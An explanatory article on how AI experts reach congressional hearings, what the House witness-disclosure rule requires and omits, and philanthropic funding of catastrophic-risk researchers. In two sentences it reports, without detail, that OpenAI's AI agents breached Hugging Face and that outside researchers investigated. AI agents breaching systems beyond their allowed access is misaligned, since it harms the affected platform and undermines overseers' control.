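# Funding disclosure and conflict-of-interest accusations against AI experts who testify to the US Congress

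## Who testifies about AI, who pays them, and what a conflict of interest is

US congressional committees get much of their information about artificial intelligence (AI) from outside experts they invite to testify at hearings. Some of these experts warn that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. Some think the harms of AI already in use deserve more attention, and some want Congress to leave the technology mostly alone. Nearly all of them receive a salary or a grant from someone with a view on the matter, and people who dislike their advice often bring this up. A funding accusation is the claim that someone's testimony or advice deserves less weight because of who pays them.

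### How experts reach a committee

Nobody can testify without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan office that does research for Congress. Members of the minority party may call their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, but senators rarely invoke that right formally, and the two parties tend to agree on the witness list. Committees sometimes invite only people who hold a particular view, according to the same office's *House Committee Hearings* (2015).

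The committee chair makes the final decision on who testifies. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You catalogued 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up a quarter of them. Corporations and trade associations together supplied about 15 percent, think tanks and universities 8 percent, and nonprofits slightly less. Committees called more witnesses from universities and think tanks when they were exploring an issue without a bill, and more from trade associations, unions and membership groups when they had a bill to build a case for.

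Three of the four witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 21 May 2025 came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the free-market R Street Institute and the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The fourth, from the AI Now Institute, was the Democrats' witness, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. The panel at a June 2026 House hearing on AI and cybersecurity included a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for large AI developers) and the chief executive of a security company, according to Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

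Experts also advise lawmakers outside hearings. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged a private bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September 2026. The planned speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

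Few members of Congress can check a technical claim about AI for themselves. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to help with technical questions, but abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues found that the committees which had relied most on Congress's own expertise later invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, so outside scientists did not make up for the loss.

Lawmakers therefore face the problem analysed in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) of how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. A novice may follow an argument and still be unable to tell whether its technical premises are true, or how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether other experts agree, what credentials each side holds, how their past claims turned out, and what interests or biases they might have. None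 of this is foolproof. A fluent answer may reflect good coaching, and agreement among many experts adds little if they all defer to the same leader. On AI catastrophe, the track record is also thin because no such event has happened.

So a senator relies heavily on the witness's standing, and a funding accusation attacks that standing. Such an attack can be rational, since interests and biases are on Goldman's list. The House's Truth in Testimony rule requires non-governmental witnesses to disclose certain funding. The Congressional Research Service explains that the rule is meant to help members evaluate testimony.

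### Three groups of expert voices

Catastrophic-risk researchers are most concerned that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, left the AI company OpenAI partly to speak more freely and now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would have automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The testimony asked Congress for much more transparency from the industry and for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and offered 10 percent as an example of a safer share. Nonprofits in this group are funded mostly by philanthropy,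 much of it from donors who share their concerns. University scientists in the group also have academic salaries and government grants, and some of the group's best-known members used to work for the companies they now criticize.

Present-harms researchers prioritize harms from AI already in use, such as bias, privacy loss and misinformation. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, was the Democrats' witness at a House subcommittee hearing in May 2025, just after the parent committee had approved a moratorium on state AI rules. Kak opposed the moratorium and, according to the House transcript, cited scams, manipulative AI companions, inscrutable systems that affect people's schooling, housing and health care, and hidden algorithms that use personal data to raise prices or depress wages. Kak argued that without state laws, consumers would have to rely on slow and costly lawsuits,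 which would come too late to remedy some of the harm. Researchers in this group tend to work at universities and nonprofits. Private foundations and government research grants usually fund their work, though technology companies have paid for some of it.

Opponents of regulation want Congress to add few new rules for AI, and often want it to stop states from adding their own. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute asked the same subcommittee for the moratorium that Kak opposed. He pointed to some 1,000 AI-related bills and the burden on small developers of satisfying hundreds of different definitions and compliance requirements. Opponents also argue that consumer-protection and civil-rights law already cover AI harms, and that Congress has a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited taxes on the internet while the industry was young. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst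 took a milder position. He preferred a single national framework to a patchwork of state laws, but warned that having no guardrails at all could do real harm. He also told the members that his firm had invested in Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral.

Companies are the most visible source of money here. They pay salaries and trade association dues, and they donate to think tanks. Foundations that favor free markets give grants too. Companies also pay for persuasion outside hearings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that the Meta-funded American Edge Project announced a seven-figure advertising campaign supporting the moratorium while the Senate was considering it.

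These labels describe priorities, and many people fit more than one. The type of payer also isn't enough to tell what position someone holds. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both issued loud warnings about AI in September 2026, while the Trump administration was trying to keep regulation from being considered.

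### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Accusations against catastrophic-risk researchers often mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to the most effective charities. Effective altruists compared causes by how many lives each dollar would save. Many of them came to believe that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to make it reliably follow human instructions and values, and AI risk became one of the movement's main causes. Quite a few took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the movement has members inside the leading AI companies as well as among their critics.

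Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its own account, *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly because outsiders confused it with Good Ventures even though it had begun to advise other donors. These donors gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and over twice that in the first part of 2025, but Tuna and Moskovitz remain its main funders.

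Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to global health, farm animal welfare, housing reform and AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that it also supports the effective altruism community. But a scientist can take its money without joining that movement, and some effective altruists have never had a grant.

Fortunes made in the AI industry may soon fund some of the scrutiny of it. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its AI agents' breach of Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. No one has pledged that sum, but it would give independent critics of these companies an indirect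 stake in their share prices.

### What a conflict of interest is

The fullest account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. A conflict exists whether or not the person's judgment is actually biased. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and a congressional witness's would be telling the committee what the evidence supports. Secondary interests include money, a funder's goodwill, promotion, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest.

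A conflict of interest is therefore a fact about a witness's situation, and does not show that the witness was dishonest or mistaken. A witness who replies "I would never let a grant affect my views" has not answered the claim that a conflict exists, because that claim is not about motives, and people can be influenced without noticing. But an accuser who finds the grant and says the witness was bought has claimed far more than the grant alone shows. The National Academies recommend judging circumstances because outsiders can seldom establish motives, and would have to pry a great deal to try.

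Some conflicts of interest are also more serious than others. The risk is higher when a payment is large relative to the person's normal income, or when the relationship lasts for years. A consulting fee paid to a researcher personally is more worrying than a grant to a university that reviews the terms. The seriousness also depends on how much harm a biased judgment could do and whether anyone independent will check it. "Funded by" can describe both a one-off speaking fee and a salary that depends on a single donor, though the two are very different by these criteria.

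A witness's interest can be financial, institutional or ideological. Suppose three witnesses oppose limits on chip exports. The first owns shares in a chipmaker, which is a financial interest. The second owns no shares but directs a university laboratory that the chipmaker supports, which is an institutional interest. The third has no tie to the company but has argued publicly for twenty years that trade restrictions always fail, and would find it painful to say otherwise now. That is an ideological interest, which the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* includes in its definition.

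Stretching the term so far is a problem because everyone who knows a subject well has convictions about it, and those convictions may be the judgment the committee wanted to hear. The National Academies defend the usual focus on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly than ambition or loyalty, though not necessarily more corrupting.

People also distinguish actual conflicts of interest from apparent ones. It is better to call a conflict actual if the risky circumstances exist, and apparent if they only seem to. Common usage suggests instead that a conflict is actual only once somebody has given in to it. By then, as the National Academies point out, the problem is no longer mainly a conflict of interest and may be outright misconduct. Suppose a reporter writes that an AI company pays a witness's institute. If it does, and the institute's budget depends on the money, the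 conflict is actual even if the witness would have given identical testimony unpaid. If the company in fact pays a different institute with a nearly identical name, the conflict was only apparent. Loose talk of appearances lets suspicious but ill-informed people make accusations about proper conduct.

### Influence and selection

Suppose a researcher doubts that AI developers should need a license, takes a grant from a foundation that favors licensing, and then speaks more favorably of licensing as the grant's renewal date approaches. This is an influence effect, meaning that money has changed what the researcher says.

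Suppose the same foundation considers ten researchers, finds three who already favor licensing, and pays their salaries for five years. By then the three have published, hired assistants and got to know committee staff, while most of the other seven have moved on to other work. A committee looking for experts will mostly find supporters of licensing, even though nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, in which money goes to researchers who already hold the funder's view and makes them more numerous and more visible.

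Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onward. A funder that builds up a field around a concern very likely selects for people who already share it, which is no evidence that any grantee changed a view to please the funder. The Chamber of Commerce presumably also hires people who already like its positions. Goldman warned against counting experts who only repeat a leader, but selection can distort the count even when every expert thinks independently. Each of the three licensing supporters may be well worth hearing, but a committee would learn more about the foundation's budget than about opinion in the field by counting them.

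## What House witnesses must disclose, and what they may leave out

The House designed its Truth in Testimony rule, clause 2(g)(5) of Rule XI, to reveal witnesses' government funding. The rule does not cover money from foundations, companies or rich individuals, which is the subject of most funding accusations against AI experts. *Rules Adopted by the Committees of the House of Representatives* (House Committee on Rules, 2025) contains the wording for 2025 and 2026.

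### The rule, part by part

Committees must get a written statement from each witness before the hearing, "to the greatest extent practicable", and the witness then summarizes it aloud. Everyone except officials speaking for a government must also include a curriculum vitae (CV), disclose certain payments, and say whether they hold positions in organizations with an interest in the subject.

The rule lets witnesses decide what to include in their CVs. Academics often list grants from every source, so a committee may learn more about private funding from a CV than from the official disclosure. But on the form that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2025) used for a hearing in June 2025, a witness could attach a biography instead, and a short biography can easily omit every grant.

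The only payments witnesses must disclose are those received in the past 36 months from the federal government or foreign governments. For federal grants and contracts, the witness lists the source and amount of each. Subgrants and subcontracts count, so a laboratory that gets Pentagon money through a larger contractor still has to report it. For money that originates with a foreign government, the witness lists the amount and the country.

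Two limits shorten the list. The money must have gone to the witness or to "an entity represented by the witness", so an employer's money counts only when the witness speaks for the employer. It must also be "related to the subject matter of the hearing", a phrase the rule doesn't define, so in practice the witness decides what is related. A grant for research on machine translation would seem to require disclosure at a general hearing on AI, but the researcher could reasonably leave it out at a hearing on AI in weapons.

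The last question is whether the witness is a fiduciary of any organization with an interest in the hearing's subject. Lawyers usually use this word for someone with a legal duty to put another party's interests first, such as a trustee. The House uses it more loosely, to include directors, officers, advisors and resident agents (people appointed to receive a company's legal papers), and the rule's list isn't exhaustive. An unpaid member of an advisory board therefore probably counts as a fiduciary, but an ordinary employee such as a staff researcher probably doesn't, since they are neither a director nor an officer. The witness doesn't have to say what the organization pays them, or who funds it.

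Committees must post the statements and disclosures online 24 hours before the witness appears if practicable, and no later than one day afterwards. They may redact details to protect the witness's privacy or security. A committee can therefore comply with the rule even if it publishes a disclosure after its members have finished asking questions.

Committees can add their own requirements, as long as these are consistent with the House rules. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) gives two examples. The Natural Resources Committee asks non-governmental witnesses about any litigation they have with the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks whether they are negotiating to receive money from a foreign government.

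### From 1997 to the current Congress

The rule dates from January 1997, and *Truth-in-Testimony Rules*, a page from the House Rules Committee, gives its original text and the official explanation. Non-governmental witnesses had to supply a CV and list their federal grants and contracts for the current fiscal year and the two before it. The aim was to let members, the press and the public see how far a witness had benefited from federal money connected with the appearance. The House wanted to know about government payments for goods, services or information, not about Social Security, Medicare or farmers' price supports.

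The 1997 text did not limit disclosure to money related to the hearing, but the explanation limited it to information relevant to the hearing's subject and to the witness's "representational capacity". So the two limits that now let witnesses leave out the most are as old as the rule.

Foreign money came in 2015. According to POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the change followed a 2014 New York Times report on foreign governments' donations to Washington think tanks. Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, proposed that witnesses disclose such funding. Speier allowed that it might not distort anyone's testimony, but wanted members to be able to judge for themselves. The House covered only money related to the hearing, which was weaker than Speier had intended. (POGO disclosed that one of its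 own directors had worked for Speier on the proposal.)

The House then added the fiduciary question in January 2021, at the suggestion of Katie Porter, another California Democrat. In *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole*, Shaw (2021) showed why it was needed with the example of Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2019 to keep investing in NATO. Flournoy's disclosure left out a seat on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, which had a contract with NATO's communications agency. Witnesses who sat on company boards had been declaring that they spoke only for themselves. Since 2021, directors have had to answer yes to the fiduciary question even when they testify as individuals.

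The House readopts its rules every two years, usually with amendments. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) lists the January 2025 amendments. None affects the disclosure clause, so the 2021 version is still in force.

### Forms from AI hearings

A witness can complete the form in a few words. In the *Witness Disclosure Requirement* for a June hearing on AI at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Asad Ramzanali (2025) gave the title "Director of AI and Technology Policy", listed "self" as the entity represented, and answered "N/A" to the question about federal and foreign-government money.

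These answers comply with the rule. Witnesses who represent only themselves have to report only what they received personally, and "N/A" means that Ramzanali had no related government money to report. The form has no line for the witness's employer, which a reader has to find in the CV, and no line for private funders. It is therefore not evidence that Ramzanali hid something, or that a witness has no funders with a view on AI policy.

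The committee's form differs slightly from the rule. It requires disclosures going back to 1 January 2020, almost five and a half years before the hearing, although the rule requires only 36 months. It covers foreign "contracts or payments" but omits the word "grants", though the attached instructions quote the rule in full. The fiduciary question has only "Yes" and "No" boxes, so a witness who ticks "Yes" doesn't have to name the organization.

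The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology does ask witnesses to name the organizations of which they are fiduciaries. Charles Isbell was a professor and the dean of a college of computing when he testified at a September 2022 hearing on managing the risks of AI. His *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2022) has "No" under the fiduciary question and "N/A" under both questions about money. The committee's questions then went beyond the House rule by covering government money received by any organization of which the witness was a fiduciary. By June 2025, its funding questions covered only the witness and the organizations the witness represented.

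Some witnesses have much more to report. Before a September 2021 hearing on research into social media data, the computer scientist Alan Mislove told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology about two National Science Foundation grants, of $799,630 and $1,697,253, and a payment of $1,504 from the competition authority of Catalonia. The form brought out even this small foreign payment, but Mislove would not have had to report a private foundation grant a thousand times larger.

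The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and Dewey Murdick, the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, appeared together as witnesses on 22 June 2023. Open Philanthropy had funded both organizations, but the rule doesn't cover philanthropic grants. Each man would probably have had to answer yes to the fiduciary question even if he had claimed to represent only himself, because he ran an organization that studies AI.

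Their completed forms are hard to find online. That isn't evidence that they failed to file, because House committees have often been careless about posting the forms. In January 2025 the House renewed a standing order to improve the website where it publishes witness disclosure forms and other committee documents, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### One professor at three hearings

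What a House witness must disclose depends heavily on the capacity in which they appear. In an invented example, a computer science professor testifies about AI risk in 2026. The professor has a $500,000 grant from the National Science Foundation to study the reliability of AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave another $2 million in 2024, and an AI company has provided free computing worth $300,000. The professor also sits, unpaid, on the advisory board of an AI safety nonprofit.

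First suppose the professor testifies before a House committee and represents "self". The professor must disclose the advisory board seat, because the rule names advisors as fiduciaries and the nonprofit clearly has an interest in the subject. The federal grant is a little less certain, because the National Science Foundation usually makes its awards to universities, and a very literal reader might argue that the professor didn't receive the money. A careful witness would list it anyway, as Mislove did. The professor would then have disclosed $500,000 of the $2.8 million.

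Now suppose that the professor represents the university. The federal grant clearly counts. So do all other AI-related federal grants and contracts that the university has received in the past 36 months, and any related money from foreign governments. At a large research university, this could mean hundreds of awards in other departments. The committee would still learn nothing about the $2 million or the free computing. The extra work also gives the professor a good reason to choose "self", even with nothing to hide.

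The professor would probably have no disclosure form to fill in for the Senate. POGO found that the Senate had no equivalent rule, and Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* reported in 2024 that the Senate still didn't require any witness to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Senate committees write their own rules and could ask for more, so a witness should check with the inviting committee.

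| The professor's ties | House, as "self" | House, for the university | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation grant, $500,000 | Probably disclosed | Disclosed | No chamber-wide rule |
| The university's other government money for AI | Not asked | Disclosed | No chamber-wide rule |
| Seat on the nonprofit's advisory board | Disclosed, but not always by name | Disclosed, but not always by name | No chamber-wide rule |
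| Open Philanthropy grant, $2 million | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Free computing from an AI company, $300,000 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

The same expert can testify in both chambers within a few months. Matheny testified about AI to a Senate committee on 8 March 2023, according to the U.S. Senate (2023), three and a half months before he appeared at the House hearing. Murdick addressed a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, less than three months after the House hearing (*Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, Murdick, 2023). The House rule applied to each of them once that year, though their employers and funders presumably changed little between the two appearances.

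No version of the House rule since 1997 would have required disclosure of the Open Philanthropy grant or the free computing. Disclosure depends on whether a government made the payment, regardless of its size or duration. This applies to every camp in the AI debate. A present-harms researcher could properly leave out a foundation grant, as the professor does, and an opponent of regulation could just as properly leave out technology companies' donations to their think tank.

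### Testifying in a personal capacity

An employer's funding most often stays off the disclosure form because the witness testifies in a personal capacity, claiming to represent only themselves. According to POGO, the House Rules Committee advised some think tanks that their experts need not disclose institutional funding if they testify as individuals. A Rules Committee spokesman explained that the parent organization's funding can be left out if the invitation letter asks for the expert as an individual. The choice therefore belongs partly to the House committee that writes the letter, and the witness may have had no say in it.

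One argument for this arrangement is that universities and many think tanks take no position on policy and their scholars disagree with each other, so a professor who claimed to speak for the whole university would usually be saying something false. The Brookings Institution gave this reason when its experts told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they represented only their personal views. Brookings witnesses still disclosed in six of their seven appearances between 2016 and 2018. In those six, they answered yes to the question about foreign money, out of caution, and linked to the institution's published list of donors.

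But an employer's money might influence witnesses even when they don't speak for the employer, because their salary is the same either way. POGO also objects that witnesses keep the prestige of the institution without disclosing its donors. Committees almost always introduced the Brookings experts by their Brookings titles, and several of the experts cited Brookings research.

Naz Durakoglu of the Atlantic Council testified on Turkey in 2017 without reporting any Turkish money. The Council's donors included a Turkish government agency, but Durakoglu worked in a different group and hadn't known about the funding. Durakoglu later tried to amend the disclosure form, but the subcommittee's staff replied that this was unnecessary and that the original was already in the record.

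The best count of how often witnesses testify in a personal capacity is from Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy. It found that 90 of the 137 think-tank witnesses (just over 65 percent) at the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024 did so. They included all eight from the American Enterprise Institute, which doesn't name its donors. One of the eight, Elisabeth Braw, first wrote on the form that she represented her employer and then crossed it out. Daniel Shapiro of the Atlantic Council testified as an individual on the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states. He therefore didn't have to report the Council's money from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which were parties to the accords.

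The Quincy Institute often disagrees with the think tanks it counted, but the forms are public, so anyone can repeat the count. More importantly, the 90 witnesses did not break the rule, and some people who testify as individuals disclose their employer's funding anyway. Still, over half of the witnesses whose think tanks took foreign-government money reported none of it.

### Missing forms and narrow answers

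POGO also checked whether witnesses and committees followed the rule as it stood by reviewing the forms of non-governmental witnesses at three House committees from 2016 to 2018.

At Foreign Affairs, about 10 percent of witnesses had not filed a form, and 77 percent had filed one and reported no foreign money related to the hearing. At Appropriations, about 26 percent had not filed. Only seven witnesses there, or 4 percent, reported relevant foreign funding, and three of the seven gave the details the rule requires. At Armed Services, about 77 percent had no form available to the public.

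The two figures of 77 percent mean different things. Many Foreign Affairs witnesses surely had no foreign funding, so a large share of negative answers is not suspicious in itself. The Armed Services figure mostly reflects how the committee handled the forms. The committee told POGO that it had not posted all the forms it received, and it put at least three online after POGO asked.

Witnesses have to disclose only money related to the hearing, and they decide what counts as related. This limit probably hides more funding than missing forms do. None of the Atlantic Council's witnesses at these committees reported any relevant foreign funding. Yet the Council's annual report listed over a dozen foreign governments or state-owned companies as major donors, and the United Arab Emirates alone gave at least $1 million in 2017. The witnesses may have reasoned that a general donation to the Council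 was unrelated to a hearing on a subject such as Syria. POGO argued that the Emirates had been involved in the Syrian war and had an obvious interest in what Congress heard about it.

Witnesses from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another large think tank, appeared 21 times before the House Foreign Affairs Committee and gave different answers. They reported no relevant foreign money on 14 disclosure forms and some on six, and one form was missing. The six forms still did not meet the rule because they listed only a combined total, without breaking it down by country.

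Outsiders can check such answers only if the institution publishes its donors. Responsible Statecraft's *Dark-money think tanks dominate House Foreign Affairs witness list* examined 622 non-governmental witnesses from the four years before 2021. Think tanks supplied 237 of them, and under 30 percent of those 237 came from institutions that fully disclosed their donors. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy, which did not fully disclose its donors, replied that it accepted no foreign money and relied on Americans. If so, its witnesses had no foreign money to report, and the rule allowed it to keep its domestic donors secret.

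POGO and the Quincy Institute looked for foreign influence on foreign and defense policy and did not study AI hearings. Their percentages can't be applied to AI witnesses, who more often come from companies and universities. Shaw does mention one AI hearing, in September 2020, when Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, testified to an Armed Services subcommittee about AI and national security. Work sat on the board of Raytheon, which had AI-related contracts with the Pentagon. The committee did not post his form, so the public could not tell whether he had disclosed his board seat.

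### Proposals for reform

Representative Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to end the exemption for personal-capacity testimony in November 2021 with H.Res. 805. Witnesses would have had to list the foreign governments, parties and state-owned entities that fund their employers, even if they did not speak for the employer or the money was unrelated to the hearing, according to Axios' *First look*. They would also have had to report paid consulting for any entity in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba. A witness who knowingly and willfully broke these rules could not have testified before the committee for three years. The resolution gained 46 cosponsors but did not advance after the House referred it to the Rules Committee, according to Legilist's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives to require a witness* (2021).

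The resolution would have done little for transparency at AI hearings, and in one respect would have reduced it. It would have replaced Porter's general fiduciary question with a narrower one about organizations that receive certain foreign payments. The hypothetical professor could then have left out the seat on the safety nonprofit's board unless the nonprofit received such payments. Flournoy's board seat at Booz Allen Hamilton might also have gone undisclosed again.

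A question about private funders would matter more. Responsible Statecraft proposed one after it found that think tanks with witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee had received at least $20 million from the top 100 Pentagon contractors between 2021 and 2024. None of the witnesses had disclosed this money, because nobody had asked them to. The House Armed Services Committee already asks witnesses about funding from contractors. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified there on a Pentagon plan for swarms of autonomous drones, he disclosed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics.

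In AI hearings, the wording of such a question would determine which witnesses looked conflicted. If it covered only companies with an interest in the hearing, the professor would have to disclose the free computing but could leave out the much larger grant from Open Philanthropy. Witnesses from industry-funded think tanks would look conflicted, while those with philanthropic funding would look independent. If it covered only foundations, the reverse would happen. A fair question would have to cover every outside funder with an interest in the subject, whether or not it makes a profit.

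Critics usually object that this would be burdensome, invade privacy, and interfere with donors' freedom of association. The burden is real, because House witnesses are unpaid apart from travel costs and a daily allowance, and a committee normally has to announce a hearing only a week ahead. A university's complete list of donors would also be of little use to anyone. But requiring disclosure only above a minimum amount would remove most of the work. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, suggested in 2020 that think tanks disclose foreign funding above $50,000 a year. Witnesses whose employers already publish their donors could link to the list, as those from Brookings did.

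Privacy matters most for personal income. Disclosing a consulting fee reveals something about a witness's earnings, and the House recognized a similar concern in 1997 when it left Social Security and Medicare out of the disclosure requirement. The existing permission to redact could cover details such as home addresses, but it couldn't reasonably cover the payer's name, since the purpose of the disclosure is to identify who paid the witness. The case for privacy is much weaker for research grants, since many foundations announce their grants themselves.

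Freedom of association is the hardest of the three. Donors to an unpopular cause may stop giving if they expect harassment, and the Supreme Court has taken this seriously since 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. A rule for witnesses would be narrower, because it would affect only organizations whose staff testify, and most witnesses can decline. But it would also be harsher, because the House publishes its forms, while California promised to keep the names confidential. Asking only about large institutional funders of work on the hearing's subject would avoid most of this difficulty. It would reveal both of the professor's undisclosed ties without exposing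 anyone who gave $100 to the nonprofit.

The official 1997 explanation said that an incomplete disclosure could lead to an objection to putting the written testimony in the hearing record, but would not stop the witness from testifying. POGO found no penalty in practice beyond the risk of criticism from a member on the House floor, and recommended that Congress bar violators from testifying again.

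Criminal law reaches only extreme cases. In July 2024, federal prosecutors charged the Korea expert Sue Mi Terry with acting as an unregistered agent of South Korea. The indictment mentions that she told the House on three disclosure forms that she was not a registered foreign agent. Responsible Statecraft noted that her 2022 form was otherwise fairly forthcoming and listed dozens of her think tank's foreign-government donors. The allegations against Terry concern secret work for a government, and a witness who merely takes a narrow view of what is "related" runs no comparable risk.

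Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation want the House Ethics Committee to judge alleged violations and bar witnesses who break the rule, with a public list of those barred. The House Committee on Rules says the Ethics Committee can investigate members, officers and employees of the House, so the House would first have to expand the committee's powers to cover witnesses. The Ethics Committee is a sensible choice because the two parties have equal numbers on it. If ordinary committees had the power, a majority could use a paperwork error to exclude an expert the minority wanted to hear.

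Members can ask witnesses about their funding without any of these reforms. Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy told Responsible Statecraft that if he were a member of Congress, he might begin by asking a think-tank witness under oath for a list of funders, if the organization didn't publish one. Senators can ask this too. In the House, the question would use up some of the five minutes each member normally gets.

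## Philanthropic grants to experts who testify about catastrophic risk

In October 2023 Politico published the most detailed funding accusation against catastrophic-risk researchers, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The accusation is roughly that Open Philanthropy pays many of the experts who advise Congress on AI, wants policymakers to concentrate on AI catastrophe, and has financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, lawmakers who hear similar warnings from a think tank, a university center and a nonprofit may mistake one donor's choices for independent agreement. The alleged result is that Congress neglects the harms of existing AI systems and considers rules, such as licenses for developers, that would protect the largest companies from competitors.

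A reader could accept one of these claims and reject the other. Grant records can show whether one donor pays many of the experts, but determining whether licensing protects big companies requires economic analysis.

Politico also described the fellows in congressional offices whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* referred to the Politico story in December 2025. Forlini reported that the Trump administration has since attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

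### The grants, checked against the funder's pages

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published their grants, so anyone can check Politico's figures. The totals in this table come from those grant pages and include money given after Politico's story appeared.

| Recipient | Politico's figures | Total on the grant pages | Witnesses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | $55 million and $42 million | $101.9 million | Dewey Murdick (House and Senate) |
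| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million and $10 million | $46 million | Jason Matheny (House and Senate), Jeff Alstott (Senate) |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Not covered | $17.7 million | Stuart Russell (Senate) |
| Center for a New American Security | No sum given | $13.6 million | None named by Politico |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | $12.5 million | None named by Politico |

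CSET began with $55 million over five years in January 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures lists another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August. Politico put the August grant at $42 million, as does CSET's own website, so the small difference doesn't suggest that Politico exaggerated. Politico's statement that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely" also seems fair. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page records $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in 2019, and Hewlett gave $3 million more in 2022. Its share of the two funders' combined giving is just under 5 percent.

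Politico's figures for RAND were, if anything, too low. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* confirms the $5.5 million grant Politico reported, but Open Philanthropy lists the biosecurity grant at $14 million, not the $10 million Politico reported. Open Philanthropy changed the amounts of several other grants after awarding them, and may have enlarged this one. Good Ventures also records $10.5 million in October 2023, the month the story ran. Four more grants followed, totaling $16 million: $2.5 million in April 2024, $2.5 million in May 2025, $5 million for several programs, and $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

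RAND could survive without this money much more easily than CSET could, because it earns most of its income from government research. But Open Philanthropy gave all these gifts in frequent small installments, to be spent at the discretion of Matheny, RAND's chief executive. If it had become unhappy with him, it could have stopped giving within months. CSET's five-year grant made up nearly its whole budget, but it gave staff more protection if the funder became unhappy with them.

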